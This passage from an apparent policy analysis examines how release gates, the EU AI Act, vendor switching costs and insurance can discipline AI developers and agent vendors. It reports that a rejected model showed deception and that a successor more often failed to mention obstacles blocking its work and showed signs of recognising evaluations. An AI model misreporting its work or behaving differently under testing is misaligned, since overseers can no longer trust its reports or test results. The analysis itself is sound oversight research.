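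It is harder to say whether the gate also disciplined OpenAI. The gate gives a rejected model no reason to be careful if the model puts no weight on release, but it can give one to the people who train the next model. They now know that the company will refuse to release a model that fails, even after planning its launch. Their estimate of qL in the discipline condition should therefore have fallen, which gives them more reason to deal with deception early in training instead of hoping that the testers will overlook it.

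OpenAI's other conduct does not settle the matter. According to its post on pacing its work, OpenAI had put its largest planned run of one kind of training on hold before it rejected GPT-6.1, so the rejection cannot have caused that caution. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says that stricter requirements are slowing its releases. One would expect slower releases from a company that takes its gate seriously, but longer testing alone could also cause them, without any change in how staff build models.

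OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. According to the company's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), it took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks and scored about the same on most other alignment tests. In two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work. Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026) that the system card also reports more signs that the model knew when it was being evaluated. The improvement in workplace tasks could mean that OpenAI trained a better model or that the model got better at taking the tests.

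Embedded assessors might be able to tell by asking how much staff time and computing power went into alignment before and after September, and whether teams began testing for deception earlier. An increase would be evidence about the developer's effort, which a model's test scores do not measure. It would not prove that the rejection caused the change, because OpenAI was also under public pressure that autumn.

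### What European law requires after deployment

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, to monitor the systems throughout their lifetimes and report serious incidents, usually within 15 days. Companies that use these systems must also monitor them and keep their logs for at least six months. An AI agent that only pays a company's invoices would probably not count as high-risk.

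A substantial modification requires a new assessment before the system can continue on the market. The Act defines such a modification as a change the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. Changes the provider described in advance, including some learning during use, do not count. Providers therefore have a reason to describe future changes broadly at the start, much as US agencies had a reason to call their changes insignificant.

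The Act also limits how long certificates from outside assessors last. They expire after at most four years for the high-risk uses the Act lists and five years for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, though a new assessment can extend them. But for most of the listed uses, providers assess their own systems and have no certificate to renew. Disciplining these providers depends mainly on the authorities discovering a breach. For a large company, fines for breaching a provider's main duties can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

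The Act originally applied these duties from August 2, 2026 for the listed uses and from August 2, 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively, at the latest. Even four years is a long time for a certificate to cover an AI agent whose underlying model may change several times a year, so the rule on modifications matters more than the expiry date.

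### When the reviewer cannot afford to refuse

A company that has built its work around one AI agent may be unable to do without it. If a careless agent would lose the company $20,000 more next term than a new one, but switching would cost $30,000, the finance manager renews it. A vendor that knows these costs has no reason to improve the agent.

She could prepare a replacement before she needs one. If a second vendor's agent already handles a tenth of the invoices, most of the work of connecting it to the bank and the delivery system is done. Switching might then cost her $5,000, which would make her threat to switch believable. She could also compare the two vendors' records from the same quarter to tell whether one vendor was careless or the month was bad for everyone.

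Utah can readily fall back on its physicians. When an agreement ends, the old rule applies again and patients return to ordinary appointments, which may be slower but are familiar. But the office that runs the pilots has an incentive to keep them going, because one of its three legal purposes is to foster innovation.

Smaller penalties are often easier to carry out. Utah can send a company back to full physician review without closing its pilot, and OpenAI rejected one model without closing its business. If an evaluator found serious faults at a leading developer, a government would probably not shut the company down, but it might bar one of the company's models from a particular use. Such a penalty lowers V for the developer by less than a shutdown would, but it may discipline the developer more because the developer expects it to happen.

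### Insurance as a second review

Utah requires companies in its prescription pilots to carry malpractice insurance that covers AI-related harm, or to self-insure. An outside insurer has reason to review a company carefully because it pays for some of the company's mistakes. Liability policies commonly last a year, and at renewal the insurer can raise the premium, add conditions or refuse cover. The insurer can make a small change when the evidence is weak, which the finance manager cannot do if her only choices are to renew or dismiss.

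Insurance can also make a company less careful. In the earlier example, an invoice agent that opened delivery records cost the company $3,000 in late payments and $6,000 in forgeries, while one that skipped them cost $60,000 in forgeries. A company with full insurance against forgery would pay $3,000 if its agent opened the records and nothing if the agent skipped them, so it would have no financial reason to want a careful agent.

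The insurer could restore the incentive by making the company bear a tenth of its losses. Careful work would then cost the company $3,600 and careless work $6,000. Alternatively, the insurer could inspect the log at renewal and add $54,000 to the premium of any company whose agent had skipped its checks. The insurer would have to catch such companies only about 6 percent of the time to make careful work cheaper, assuming they could not avoid the increase by switching insurers.

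A company that insures itself still has the incentive but no longer has an outside reviewer. If it has little money, it may be unable to pay for a large loss. Part of the harm then falls on patients or customers, which weakens the incentive. State regulators can guard against this by requiring proof that the company can pay.

Insurers are likely to do this job best for frequent, moderate losses, such as forged invoices, because they could learn from a few years of claims which agents are careful. They would have much more trouble with a rare failure that affects every copy of a model at once. A thousand insured companies using the same agent could all claim in the same week, and the insurer could learn little about that risk from a long period without claims. Premiums based on past claims would then be low, and the developer would have little financial reason to prevent the failure.
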